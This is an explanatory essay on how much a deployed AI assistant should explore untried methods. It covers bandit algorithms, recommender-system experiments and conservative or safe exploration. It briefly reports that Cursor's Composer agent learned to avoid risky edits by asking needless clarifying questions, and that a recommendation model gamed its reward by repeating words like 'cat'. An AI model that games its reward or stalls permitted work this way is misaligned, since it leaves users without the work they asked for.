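# How much exploratory behavior a deployed AI assistant should show its users

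## What does it mean for a deployed assistant to explore?

An AI assistant usually has more than one way to carry out a request. Suppose a user asks it to move a weekly meeting of eight people to a time that suits them all. The assistant can email each person, collect the answers and change the calendar entry, as it has done many times. It can also use a scheduling tool that the user's company connected last week, which reads all eight calendars and rebooks the meeting in one step. The tool may finish in a minute what takes a day by email, but it may also cancel the old invitations and delete the documents attached to them.

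Picking the tool is exploration, which means choosing an option whose result is uncertain over the one that currently looks best. Sending the emails is exploitation, which in this field simply means choosing the option that looks best on present knowledge. The emails are also the baseline, the accepted approach against which the user would compare anything new. A deployed assistant is one that real people already use, rather than one still in training or testing, so the choice affects someone's actual meeting. An assistant that acts through tools, such as email and calendars, is also called an agent.

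Researchers have studied this kind of choice since the 1930s, at first with medical trials in mind. They call it a bandit problem, meaning a repeated choice among options of unknown value in which the chooser sees only the result of the option chosen. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. The site never finds out whether another headline would have done better. Someone who invests a dollar in one stock each morning has an easier problem, because they can see by evening how all the other stocks did too. The assistant with the meeting is in the same position as the news site, because it learns nothing about the tool as long as it sends emails.

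Regret, the usual score for a strategy, is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If the best option gives an average reward of μ, regret over T rounds is T × μ minus the strategy's expected total reward. Regret compares a strategy with the best option, which may be better than the baseline. Suppose the emails work 70% of the time and the tool, unknown to anyone, works 90% of the time. An assistant that sends emails for a hundred requests has a regret of 20 successes but never falls below the baseline. If the tool works only 40% of the time and the assistant tries it ten times before dropping it, regret is just 3, but those ten requests had a lower chance of success than the emails would have given them.

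### How bandit algorithms choose

A learner that tries every option once and then always picks the one with the best average so far can get stuck with a worse option. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show this in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* with two options. The first always gives half a point. The second gives a full point three times in four and nothing otherwise, so it is better by a quarter of a point on average. But one time in four, the second option gives nothing on its first trial, and the learner never tries it again. Over a thousand rounds, it then earns on average about 250 fewer points than it would have with the second option. If the learner could see what both options gave in every round, it would soon correct its estimate and switch.

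Epsilon-greedy fixes this by picking an option at random in a small share of rounds, ε (epsilon), and picking the option with the best average so far in the rest. It is easy to build but somewhat wasteful, because the random picks keep including options that the data have already shown to be poor.

The upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB) adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average reward, then picks the option with the highest total. The margin is wide after a few trials and shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. UCB can therefore pick a little-tried option even when its average is lower than another's. Further trials either show that the option is good or shrink its margin until another option has a higher total.

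Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over how good each option might be. It draws a random value for each option from that distribution, picks the option with the highest value, and updates the distribution with the result. How often it picks an option therefore about matches the probability that the option is the best one.

The difference in waste is large over long runs. In the worst case, the regret of epsilon-greedy grows with T to the power 2/3, and that of UCB with the square root of T. Thompson sampling's regret also grows with the square root of T when averaged over its starting probabilities. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and the number of options, regret after a million rounds would be about 10,000 points for epsilon-greedy and about 1,000 for the other two. These guarantees apply to total regret, where a ruined meeting counts only as a low reward. Limiting the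 harm of individual trials requires additional methods.

### Three kinds of exploration

People use "explore" for at least three things an assistant might do, and the case for each depends on who bears the burden and who benefits.

Bandit theory is about trying options in order to learn. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this with live users. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the model acts partly at random while the company records which suggestions programmers accept. Training then reinforces the behavior that led to acceptance. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. A suggestion with acceptance probability p therefore has an expected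 score of p − 0.25, so the model does best by making no suggestion when p is below 25%. Rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

A poor suggestion briefly distracts the programmer who gets it, but Cursor and the users of its next version benefit. This is easy to defend because most programmers both see poor suggestions and benefit from earlier ones many times a day. It would be much harder to defend if failed trials were more disruptive.

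Using an unfamiliar method to finish a task has a different purpose. The assistant picks the scheduling tool to get this meeting moved, and anything learned about the tool is a by-product. The user who made the request gets the benefit and bears the risk, though the seven colleagues may bear some of the risk too. The bandit definition fits this case only loosely. If the assistant's best estimate favours the tool, picking it is strictly exploitation, even if it looks odd from outside. That distinction probably matters little to the user, because an estimate for a method that nobody has used in this setting is mostly guesswork.

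An assistant can also suggest something new and let the user decide. It might mention the scheduling tool and ask whether to use it, just as a film service might list an unfamiliar title. Considering the suggestion takes some attention, and accepting it puts the meeting or the evening at risk. But the user may find something they would otherwise have missed, and the provider learns a little about what people like. Declining a suggestion has almost no consequences for the user, whereas a tool that acts without asking has already changed the calendar by the time the user finds out.

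These activities also require different abilities. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) tested language models on exploring and exploiting separately. When there were many options with meaningful descriptions, the models helped by suggesting good candidates to try. All of them did worse than a simple linear regression at working out the best choice from past results. A model may therefore suggest good options but evaluate their results poorly.

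One act can be more than one kind of exploration. A Tab suggestion is an offer that the programmer can ignore, and it is also a trial whose result is used in the next round of training, though the programmer sees only the offer on the screen.

### Where the lesson of a trial goes

A bandit algorithm updates its estimates after every round, but most assistants built on language models keep the same weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. Between releases, nothing that users type changes the model. When Anthropic's assistant Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching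 AI to learn* explains. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the practice of keeping weights fixed to the cost and complexity of constant retraining.

So whether the scheduling tool works or wrecks the invitations, the assistant can keep that result in only a few places. It stays in the conversation until the conversation ends. A stored memory, meaning notes or records that the assistant reads before later tasks, can keep it longer, and the effect on those tasks can be large. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 109 tasks in four settings, including fixing bugs in one code library and repairing queries to one database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from it. With no record of earlier tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. When it could see its own past attempts and their outcomes,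 the best arrangement reached 49.4%, and also updating its weights raised that to 51.6%.

An assistant would probably learn less from ordinary use than those numbers suggest. The model made sixteen parallel attempts at each task per round, in fresh copies of the environment, and an automatic grader reported how each attempt went. The user with the meeting gives the assistant one attempt and perhaps a complaint. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that, with memory, the model looked things up less often, as one would hope, but frequently skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, describes a related weakness. Agents tend to repeat whatever sequence of steps worked before, which can be a mistake when the context has changed even slightly.

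The remaining places, product tests and later training, belong to the developer. In a product test (an A/B test), a company gives some users one version and others another, and compares the results. In later training, it uses what happened with users to update the model's weights. Cursor does both unusually quickly with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company trains on users' responses and ships a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

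The scoring determines what such training preserves, and a system that learns from its users can learn to stop trying things. At one point Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the scoring never penalised it for leaving code unwritten. The rate of edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

Trying an option in order to learn makes sense only if the assistant or someone else can use the lesson later. Otherwise, the user bears the risk and nobody learns from it. The lesson's value depends on how many later tasks it can help with.

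### When a trial pays

Put numbers on the meeting. The emails succeed 70% of the time. The tool is either a good version that succeeds 90% of the time or a bad one that succeeds 40% of the time, with equal odds, and for now assume that one trial reveals which. The tool's average is 65%, so the trial costs 0.05 of a success on the task where it happens. Afterwards the assistant uses the tool if it is good and goes back to the emails if it is bad, which gives an average of 80% on every later task, or 0.10 more than before. Over n tasks the gain is therefore

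0.10(n − 1) − 0.05.

A trial has a negative net value if there is only one task, but a positive one if there are two or more. Delaying a worthwhile trial only reduces the number of tasks that can use its result, so the assistant should run it on the first task.

Suppose the bad version also causes a one-off loss worth two successes (the lost invitations and the apologies). At even odds, this adds 1 to the expected loss, so the gain becomes 0.10(n − 1) − 1.05 and the trial is worthwhile only if n is at least 12. The starting odds matter as well. If the chance of a good version is one in five, n must be at least 7 even without the damage.

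One trial can't settle whether the tool is good, because the bad version also succeeds 40% of the time. After one success, the chance that the tool is good rises from 50% to 69%, which is also how often Thompson sampling would pick it for the next request. After one failure, the chance falls to 14%. If the assistant commits to a tool based on that one outcome, each later task gains 0.03 on average, instead of the 0.10 it would gain if one trial settled the matter. With the damage included, and assuming it isn't noticed soon enough to reveal the bad version, the trial produces a net gain only from the thirty-seventh task.

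| Tasks (n) | Trial reveals the version | Same, with possible damage | Trial shows one outcome | Same, with possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −1.05 | −0.05 | −1.05 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.95 | −0.02 | −1.02 |
| 3 | +0.15 | −0.85 | +0.01 | −0.99 |
| 12 | +1.05 | +0.05 | +0.28 | −0.72 |
| 37 | +3.55 | +2.55 | +1.03 | +0.03 |

More trials would help, and a few would be enough here. Three successes in a row put the chance of a good version at 92%, because 90% and 40% are far apart. In the two-option analysis in *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024), the number of trials needed to tell the options apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so half the gap takes about four times as many trials.

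So far, the user who tries the tool also has the later tasks, and so recovers the loss from the trial. Suppose instead that a thousand people each make one request. The emails are more likely to succeed for each of them, 70% against 65%, so if they choose for themselves, nobody ever tries the tool. Slivkins describes how this happens in general. Once the favourite option has done better than people expect the alternative to do, everyone who comes later chooses it, and the alternative goes untried even if it is far better. A single trial that revealed the tool's version would be worth almost 100 extra successes across the thousand people, but the first person to ask would bear the whole expected loss of 0.05 of a success, or 1.05 with the damage.

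Research on this problem mostly assumes that a platform has to persuade people to explore. In *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020), for instance, the platform can recommend an option but cannot force anyone to take it. An assistant that chooses its own methods doesn't need to persuade its users. Its developer could send one request in a thousand to the new tool without the person who made it ever knowing. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, asks, among other questions about systems that experiment on people autonomously, whether it is fair to burden one user in this way for the benefit of the rest.

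## What does exploration cost and gain in recommender systems?

Most live evidence on exploration comes from recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products each user sees. A large video service makes billions of these choices a day, so it can use a small share of them to try uncertain options and observe the effect on millions of people.

### Learning only from one's own choices

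A recommender learns from a log of what it showed and how people responded. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who would like basketball videos but has never seen one on the service. The log contains no evidence of this interest, so the model ranks basketball low, the user sees none, and the next log contains no evidence either. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's choices produce the data it uses to make later ones.

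Retraining can strengthen the feedback loop. The ranking model for YouTube Music's homepage trains continuously on the past four weeks of activity. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that songs people have already played attract clicks at a high rate, so the model ranks them high and they collect still more clicks. A song released yesterday is at a disadvantage because it has no such history. The log doesn't reveal this problem, since the model may be predicting replays very well.

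Exploration can break the loop in two places. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes user exploration, which shows people subjects that are new to them, from item exploration, which gives new or little-seen videos a chance with some audience. User exploration tests whether a particular person, such as the basketball fan, will like videos that may already have millions of views, while item exploration tests whether a video uploaded this morning appeals to anyone. A user who discovers basketball benefits directly, but when someone sits through a dull new upload, the benefit goes mostly to other people, who are spared it.

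### The Facebook Watch experiment

Mahajan and colleagues at Meta tested user exploration on Facebook Watch, a video service with more than 1.25 billion monthly viewers. Their system looked for creators similar to those a user already watched, removed low-quality creators and any the user had engaged with before, and chose among the rest by Thompson sampling. The ordinary ranking model would have ranked these creators' videos low because its predictions for them were uncertain, so a separate step inserted them and held their share at about 6% of what the user saw.

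The four-week experiment measured the downside of showing uncertain videos separately from the benefit of learning from them. The researchers trained two versions of the ranking model, one with the data from exploration and one without. They kept the training sets the same size by removing some ordinary data from the first version's set. They then split users into four groups: one got neither exploratory videos nor the model that had learned from them, one got both, one got only the videos, and one got only the model. The table compares the other three groups with the group that got neither.

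| Group | Engagement | Strong creator connections | New strong connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% | +0.11% |
| Model trained on exploration data only | +0.28% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Both | No clear change | +3.50% | +0.85% |

Showing the videos without learning from them reduced engagement (watching, clicking and similar activity) by 0.53%. If the whole loss fell on the exploratory 6%, those videos drew about 9% less engagement on average than the ones they replaced. The filtering beforehand probably helped keep this loss modest.

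The users who got only the better-informed model gained 0.28% without seeing any exploratory videos. Like the later customers in the scheduling tool example, they benefited from a trial that other people went through. Users who got both the model and the exploratory videos showed no measurable change in engagement or in how often they came back.

The clearest gain was a 3.50% rise in strong creator connections, far more than the two separate effects combined. A user has a strong connection with a creator after engaging with them at least a set number of times within a set number of days (Meta withheld both numbers). The combined effect is probably larger because a user has to see a new creator more than once before a habit can form, and a model trained on exploration data is more likely to show that creator again.

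Meta chose this measure because watch time can fall for a while during exploration, and showed that the measure correlates with later engagement. The choice is reasonable, but it means the largest gain is in a measure designed to detect the benefits of exploring. The experiment found a small loss in engagement itself, a smaller gain and roughly no net effect.

### Why an ordinary test misses the benefit

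Item exploration is harder to measure. Suppose a service lets 5% of its users explore, and they discover an excellent new video. Their responses give the recommender data on the video, so it can then offer it to the other 95%. Both groups benefit, but only the explorers had to watch the bad videos too. A normal A/B test compares the two groups, so it mainly shows the downside of exploring.

Su and colleagues at Google got around this on a short-video platform with billions of users by splitting the videos as well as the users, so that the test group and the comparison group could each receive only their own set of videos. They matched each group's share of videos to its share of users, for example 5% of each, because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would have spread their attention across too many videos to change anything. They often kept all of a creator's videos in the same set.

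On the exploring side, the platform reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for those slots and had to compete like any other. The researchers counted only what happened after that point, so a video could not score well just because it had been shown to many people in the reserved slots.

Many more videos found an audience on the exploring side. The number that got over 100 positive responses in the week after losing their reserved slots was 119.4% higher than on the other side, and the number that got over 1,000 was 58.5% higher. Over three months, the increase was about 50% at every level checked, from 10,000 responses (48.2%) to 10 million (53.8%). The reserved slots therefore turned up future hits as well as minor successes. The gap also widened with time, because creators on the exploring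 side produced more videos that found viewers.

To test whether a larger supply of successful videos makes viewers better off, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from each user in the test group for four weeks. They measured the number of satisfied daily users, based on a prediction of how people would answer a satisfaction survey. That number fell, and it fell further when they hid more videos and as the weeks went by.

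The case for item exploration combines these two results. Exploring adds videos that people like, and removing videos makes people less satisfied, so exploring should make them more satisfied. The removal result is the weaker support, because random removal also hides established favourites, which viewers may miss more than they would value an equal number of new discoveries. Su and colleagues expect the benefit to level off once the catalogue is large enough.

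They also tested exploration directly, with a method called a neural linear bandit. A neural network turns each pairing of a user and a video into a list of numbers, φ, and predicts from it whether the user will finish the video. The bandit adds an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is:

variance = σ² φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Here σ² is a constant for noise, and Σ accumulates the φ values of past pairings. The variance is large when a pairing is unlike those in the log. The system then ranks the videos by Thompson sampling, using the prediction and this variance. In practice, the uncertainty was highest for new and unpopular videos and hardly varied with how active a user was.

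The bandit ran for six weeks on 0.3% of traffic, against a comparison group of equal size. Positive responses to recent videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the video's age. People responded well to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. In a separate test that split both users and videos into groups, the bandit increased the number of videos that found an early audience by a little over 5%, far less than the reserved slots had. The bandit explores more gently, and here it did no visible harm to users even in the short run.

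A final experiment, much like Meta's, isolated the value of exploration data. For three months, one model trained only on logs from a system that explored, and another only on logs from a system that didn't. Both then served users without exploring. The model trained on exploration data satisfied users more, and its lead was still growing when the experiment ended, so four weeks was probably too short for Meta to see the full value of what its model had learned.

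### Novel is not the same as welcome

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), also from Google, compares two ways of showing people unfamiliar things. One rewarded the model for spreading its recommendations more evenly over the catalogue. The other multiplied the reward by four, but only when a user enjoyed something on a topic they had not engaged with in the past week. The researchers call a recommendation serendipitous if it is both surprising and relevant.

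In tests on past data, both methods made recommendations more diverse, scoring about 0.86 compared with 0.78 for the ordinary system. The ordinary system scored 0.037 for serendipity, compared with 0.033 for the even spread and 0.044 for the bonus.

Live users responded very differently. The even spread did not significantly improve their enjoyment, and its stronger setting made the results slightly worse. The bonus significantly improved enjoyment, and its effect grew over six weeks. When the team also marked surprising successes in each user's history so the model could follow them up, more of the casual users (those active on one to four days in two weeks) became core users.

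This comparison does not completely isolate serendipity, because the even spread also lowered accuracy more than the bonus did (to 0.053, against 0.063). But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since people enjoyed the version with the bonus more than the ordinary system, which had the highest accuracy (0.070). The kind of surprise also mattered. Enjoyment did not change when the team gave the bonus for unfamiliar creators instead of unfamiliar topics.

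### New live results from 2025 and 2026

These earlier systems had to find promising interests in their own logs, which the feedback loop had already narrowed. A language model adds knowledge from outside those logs. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses two versions of Google's Gemini on a short-video platform. The first takes two of a user's recent interests and proposes new ones. The second, trained on how large numbers of users responded to earlier proposals, picks the interests people are likely to enjoy. A conventional recommender then chooses individual videos within those interests.

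The team had first tried to train one model to do both jobs, but it soon began to repeat words such as "cat" and "toys", which earned high rewards, and the share of its answers in the right format fell from over 99% to 2%. Using two separate models worked better. In live tests, they showed people a higher share of unfamiliar interests than any other recommender on the platform that the team compared, and people watched more of what they suggested than they did with recommenders built purely for exploitation. Wang and colleagues give the sizes of these gains only in charts. The platform now uses the system.

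Harris and Slivkins found that language models were good at suggesting candidates but poor at judging them from past results. This platform's division of labour fits that finding, because a specially trained model does the judging.

Dewu, a Chinese shopping app, added a language-model channel of this kind for 10% of its users. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that two measures of novelty rose by 4.62% and 4.85%. The older channels also supplied more novel items. Novel items made up 14.24% of what the comparison group saw. For users with the new channel, they made up 26.53% of what that channel supplied and 16.17% of what the older channels supplied. The older channels had learned from people's responses to the new items, so the feedback loop that normally narrows recommendations was broadening them slightly.

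Viewing rose in two tests. In *NEXT* (2026), a model that reads both images and text suggested follow-up videos on a platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos people saw by 0.51%, with no significant increase in complaints or other negative feedback. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) tested a recommender designed to take curiosity into account in an experiment with 516,201 people. Viewing rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, about a quarter of the average video's length, and the platform has kept the system.

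Ranganathan and colleagues offer the most useful recent comparison because they tested all six methods on YouTube Music's homepage. Each test ran for two weeks and reached millions of daily visitors. The table shows the statistically significant changes, with a dash where there was none. The fifth row is a check in which the model estimated its own uncertainty but the ranking ignored the estimate.

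| Method | Use of day-old releases | Use of music new to the listener | Variety of artists | Homepage engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise recent releases in the ranking | – | – | – | −0.28% |
| Mix items of different ages | – | – | −1.17% | – |
| Give recent days more weight in training | – | +0.91% | −0.27% | – |
| Correct for position on the page | – | +4.70% | +0.79% | – |
| Estimate uncertainty but ignore it | +5.32% | – | – | – |
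| Raise uncertain items in the ranking | +7.75% | – | −0.95% | – |
| Give uncertain items more weight in training | +4.33% | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% |

The simplest method, raising recent releases in the ranking, worked for only a few days. People saw many more new songs at first, so a measurement of only the first day would have shown a success. But people didn't click on enough of the new songs, so other parts of the system pushed the ignored ones back down.

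User exploration and item exploration also responded differently to the same changes. Ranking uncertain items higher helped new releases but did nothing for older music that a listener had never heard. Correcting for position, which removes the advantage items get from being at the top of the page, helped people find music that was new to them, but the use of releases up to a week old fell by 3.39%. A service that wants more exploration therefore has to decide which kind to increase.

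Most of the apparent benefit of exploring may have come from a side effect of training the model differently. Raising uncertain items produced the largest gain for new releases, 7.75%, but adding the uncertainty estimate without using it (fifth row) produced a rise of 5.32%, which Ranganathan and colleagues cannot fully explain. The margins of error around the two figures overlap a good deal.

### Letting users choose how much

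A service could avoid guessing how much novelty each person wants by giving them a control. There is much less evidence for this. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender with a setting that fills up to two-thirds of the list with kinds of film the user seldom watches. The test used 300 simulated users. The language model DeepSeek-V3 read a viewing history and chose between a list with exploration and one without. With histories of 50 films and lists of five, it chose the exploratory list in 72.7% of cases. With histories of ten films, it did so in 48.3% of cases, and in only 37.7% when the lists were longer.

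These results are weak evidence about real viewers. Bianchi also checked whether each list contained any film that the person behind the history had rated highly. A standard recommender's list did for 65% to 80% of users, while the new system's list did for only 1% to 3%, with or without exploration. The simulated users were therefore choosing between two lists of films that the real users had mostly not picked. These figures contradict Bianchi's earlier paper on the same system, *Beyond Relevance* (2025), which described it as keeping recommendations relevant.

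Work on past data also suggests that people with short histories want less novelty. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) defines a saturation point beyond which more exploration doesn't benefit a user further. In old records of film ratings and music listening, people with short histories reached it sooner. One of the paper's two measures of benefit was whether a list contained the item that the person chose next, but the people in the records had never seen those lists. The developers of NEXT reject such measures for exploration because they reward repeating the past. However, a 2014 study with real people, cited in the introductory book *Recommender Systems* (2023), also found that too many unfamiliar films could put people off, although they liked diverse recommendations.

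If the pattern holds, new users may be the least willing to put up with exploratory recommendations, even though the system has the most to learn about them.

Labelling exploratory recommendations may help. In *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021), 94 paid participants used one interface that labelled the exploratory items and one that mixed them in without labels. They gave significantly more feedback on the labelled items and rated that interface higher for trust and satisfaction. Labels take little effort to add, and the extra feedback makes each trial more informative. But paid participants may be more patient than people choosing a film at home.

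### How far to trust the numbers

Nearly all the large experiments come from the companies that run the platforms or from people working with them. Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments, and the papers omit important details, such as how Meta defines a strong connection and how large several of Google's gains were. Several papers describe systems that the company later adopted. Failed attempts at exploration are less likely to be published, so the published results probably look better than those of a typical attempt.

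The tests are also short for measuring effects that build up slowly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects experience from several platforms, reports that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily use. A four-week test would then measure only about half of that effect. An effect can also change direction over time. When Facebook stopped sending people irrelevant notifications, time on the service fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. This result supports the idea that an early loss need not last, although Facebook was not testing exploration.

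A more basic problem is that engagement may not be a benefit at all. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) says researchers generally agree that engagement leads to long-term satisfaction. A campaign on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users is a counterexample. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied it in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app ranked these videos higher for a random group of users until each had received one. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

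Luo and colleagues explain this as accidental exploration. In their account, the app had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and the recommender supplied more after the reminders revealed the demand. The effect is large for a single boosted video per person, and the evidence for the explanation is later changes in people's feeds, which are consistent with it but don't prove it. Either way, the extra viewing would count as a success for exploration in a standard report, although the campaign's stated purpose was to get those people to go to bed.

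Companies have a financial reason to prefer the standard count. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* estimates that its extra viewing would bring in an additional US$101–108 million a year if all the platform's users responded like those in the experiment. Survey-based measures such as Google's are closer to what users want, but even these rely on a model's prediction of the answers. For *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about recommenders on Chinese platforms for local services. They note that people do not always find recommendations better when a company's measures score them highly.

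The finding that exploration does little harm is more solid, but it depends on how bad a failed recommendation is for the user. In a case study for *WatchLens* (2026), a tool for running recommendation experiments outside the big platforms, people who got more varied suggestions went back to the main feed more often than people who got similar ones, but left the service about as often. On the app that Luo and colleagues studied, a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more and swipes past the other 280. If 6% of the feed were exploratory, as on Facebook Watch, the user would get about 24 exploratory videos a day, and most of the failures would take a few seconds each.

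At the same rate, an assistant that handles ten requests a week would run one trial about every twelve days. It would learn very slowly, and a user whose meeting invitations have disappeared cannot skip past the mistake as they could skip a bad recommendation.

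## How can the harm from exploration be kept under a limit?

Safe exploration is the study of how to learn by trial while keeping the harm from the trials within a limit. The methods differ in how harm is defined and in what the learner must know beforehand.

### A floor under total reward

In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Wu, Shariff and colleagues describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any moment. Ordinary bandit algorithms don't suit Zonlex because they experiment most at the start. The proposed rule is that after every round t,

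total reward ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀,

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per round and α is the share the company is willing to lose. The main version of the rule counts the average reward of each option chosen, not the actual result, so bad luck alone doesn't break it.

The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget for exploring. Each use of the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, because the baseline earns μ₀ while the floor rises by only (1 − α)μ₀. An option that earns less than (1 − α)μ₀ on average uses the budget up. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

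1. For each option, it calculates a range that very probably contains the option's average reward.
2. It finds the option whose range has the highest top, as ordinary UCB does.
3. It works out what the budget would be after using that option, valuing this trial and all earlier ones at the bottom of their ranges.
4. If the budget would be zero or more, it uses the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

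For an untried option, the bottom of the range is zero. A trial then takes (1 − α)μ₀ from the budget, so the assistant must use the baseline (1 − α)/α times first. That is 19 times if α is 5% and 9 times if α is 10%. At ten requests a week, the assistant could try the scheduling tool once every two weeks with α at 5%, or once a week with α at 10%.

Each of the first few trials uses this much of the budget, because a few successes are weak evidence. With yes-or-no results, a tool that works nine times in ten needs about five trials before the lower end of its 95% confidence range rises above zero. At α = 5%, that takes a hundred requests, or ten weeks. Later trials use less of the budget, and step 3 also revalues the earlier ones, so a good tool gradually restores the budget used on it.

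Knowing more about the worst case greatly changes how many emails the assistant needs before it can try the tool. If it knew that the tool could be no worse than the bad version in the earlier example (40% success, against 70% for the emails), it would need eight emails before a trial at α = 5%. If the bad version also caused a loss equal to two successes, the assistant would need 65.

The floor adds little to regret in the long run. Conservative UCB adds an amount to ordinary UCB's regret that is proportional to the number of options divided by αμ₀ and grows only logarithmically with time. A simpler approach is to use the baseline until the budget covers everything UCB could lose, then start exploring. This can multiply the whole regret by 1/(αμ₀), or about 29 with these numbers. In the earlier million-round example, where UCB's regret was about 1,000, the assistant would send emails for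 roughly the first 29,000 requests. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB, even if the floor applies only at the end.

Later papers loosen the original assumptions. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the best choice depend on the circumstances, such as who the customer is. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the reward actually received. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) allows the set of options to change from round to round and adds an optional reserve, a fixed extra loss that someone agrees in advance to accept. With α at 5%, a reserve of two-thirds of a success would let the assistant try the tool on the first request, but it would not make the tool any safer.

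### Harm that an average hides

The budget treats all losses as interchangeable, so an assistant that moves nineteen meetings without trouble is allowed to ruin the twentieth, even if it is a job interview. The rule also assumes that later rewards can make up for a loss, which is doubtful when the loss is a user's permanently deleted documents.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the budget to problems in which actions change later situations, and points out that returning to the baseline may then not add to the budget immediately. For example, if the tool has scrambled eight calendars, an assistant that goes back to email starts from a worse position than one that used email throughout.

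A Markov decision process is a model in which each action earns a reward and moves an agent from one state, or situation, to another. Most exploration methods assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can eventually undo any mistake. But a helicopter cannot undo a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore allow a plan only if the agent, recalled at a random time, could return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability.

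The agent has to know enough to get back. In one of their examples, a return route certainly exists, but the agent can't tell which of two routes it is, so setting out is unsafe. An assistant would be in a similar position if it knew that one of two systems held a backup of the calendar, but not which one, and restoring from the wrong one would overwrite everything.

Finding all the plans that meet this condition is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their algorithm first works out the best way home from every state, then chooses the most informative plan that keeps the chance of getting home high enough.

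They tested it on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in its uncertainty about the heights.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
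|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover quickly got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest of these limits more than doubled what it learned. This result comes from only one simulated landscape, and the benefit depends on the terrain having traps. On open ground, the same limit could only reduce what the rover learned. A 30% chance of losing a real rover would also be hard to accept, however much it learned.

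Even an agent that has a way back can do harm before it returns. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires each step to be safe and a safe way back to exist. On a smaller piece of the same kind of terrain, this method explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that checked only whether each step was safe soon reached a place with no safe path onward.

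An assistant's closest equivalent to a way back is undoing its actions. Saving a copy of the calendar and the attached documents before it runs the scheduling tool removes much of the risk. But restoring the calendar doesn't reverse the effects of a cancellation notice that eight people have already read, and one of them may have booked something else.

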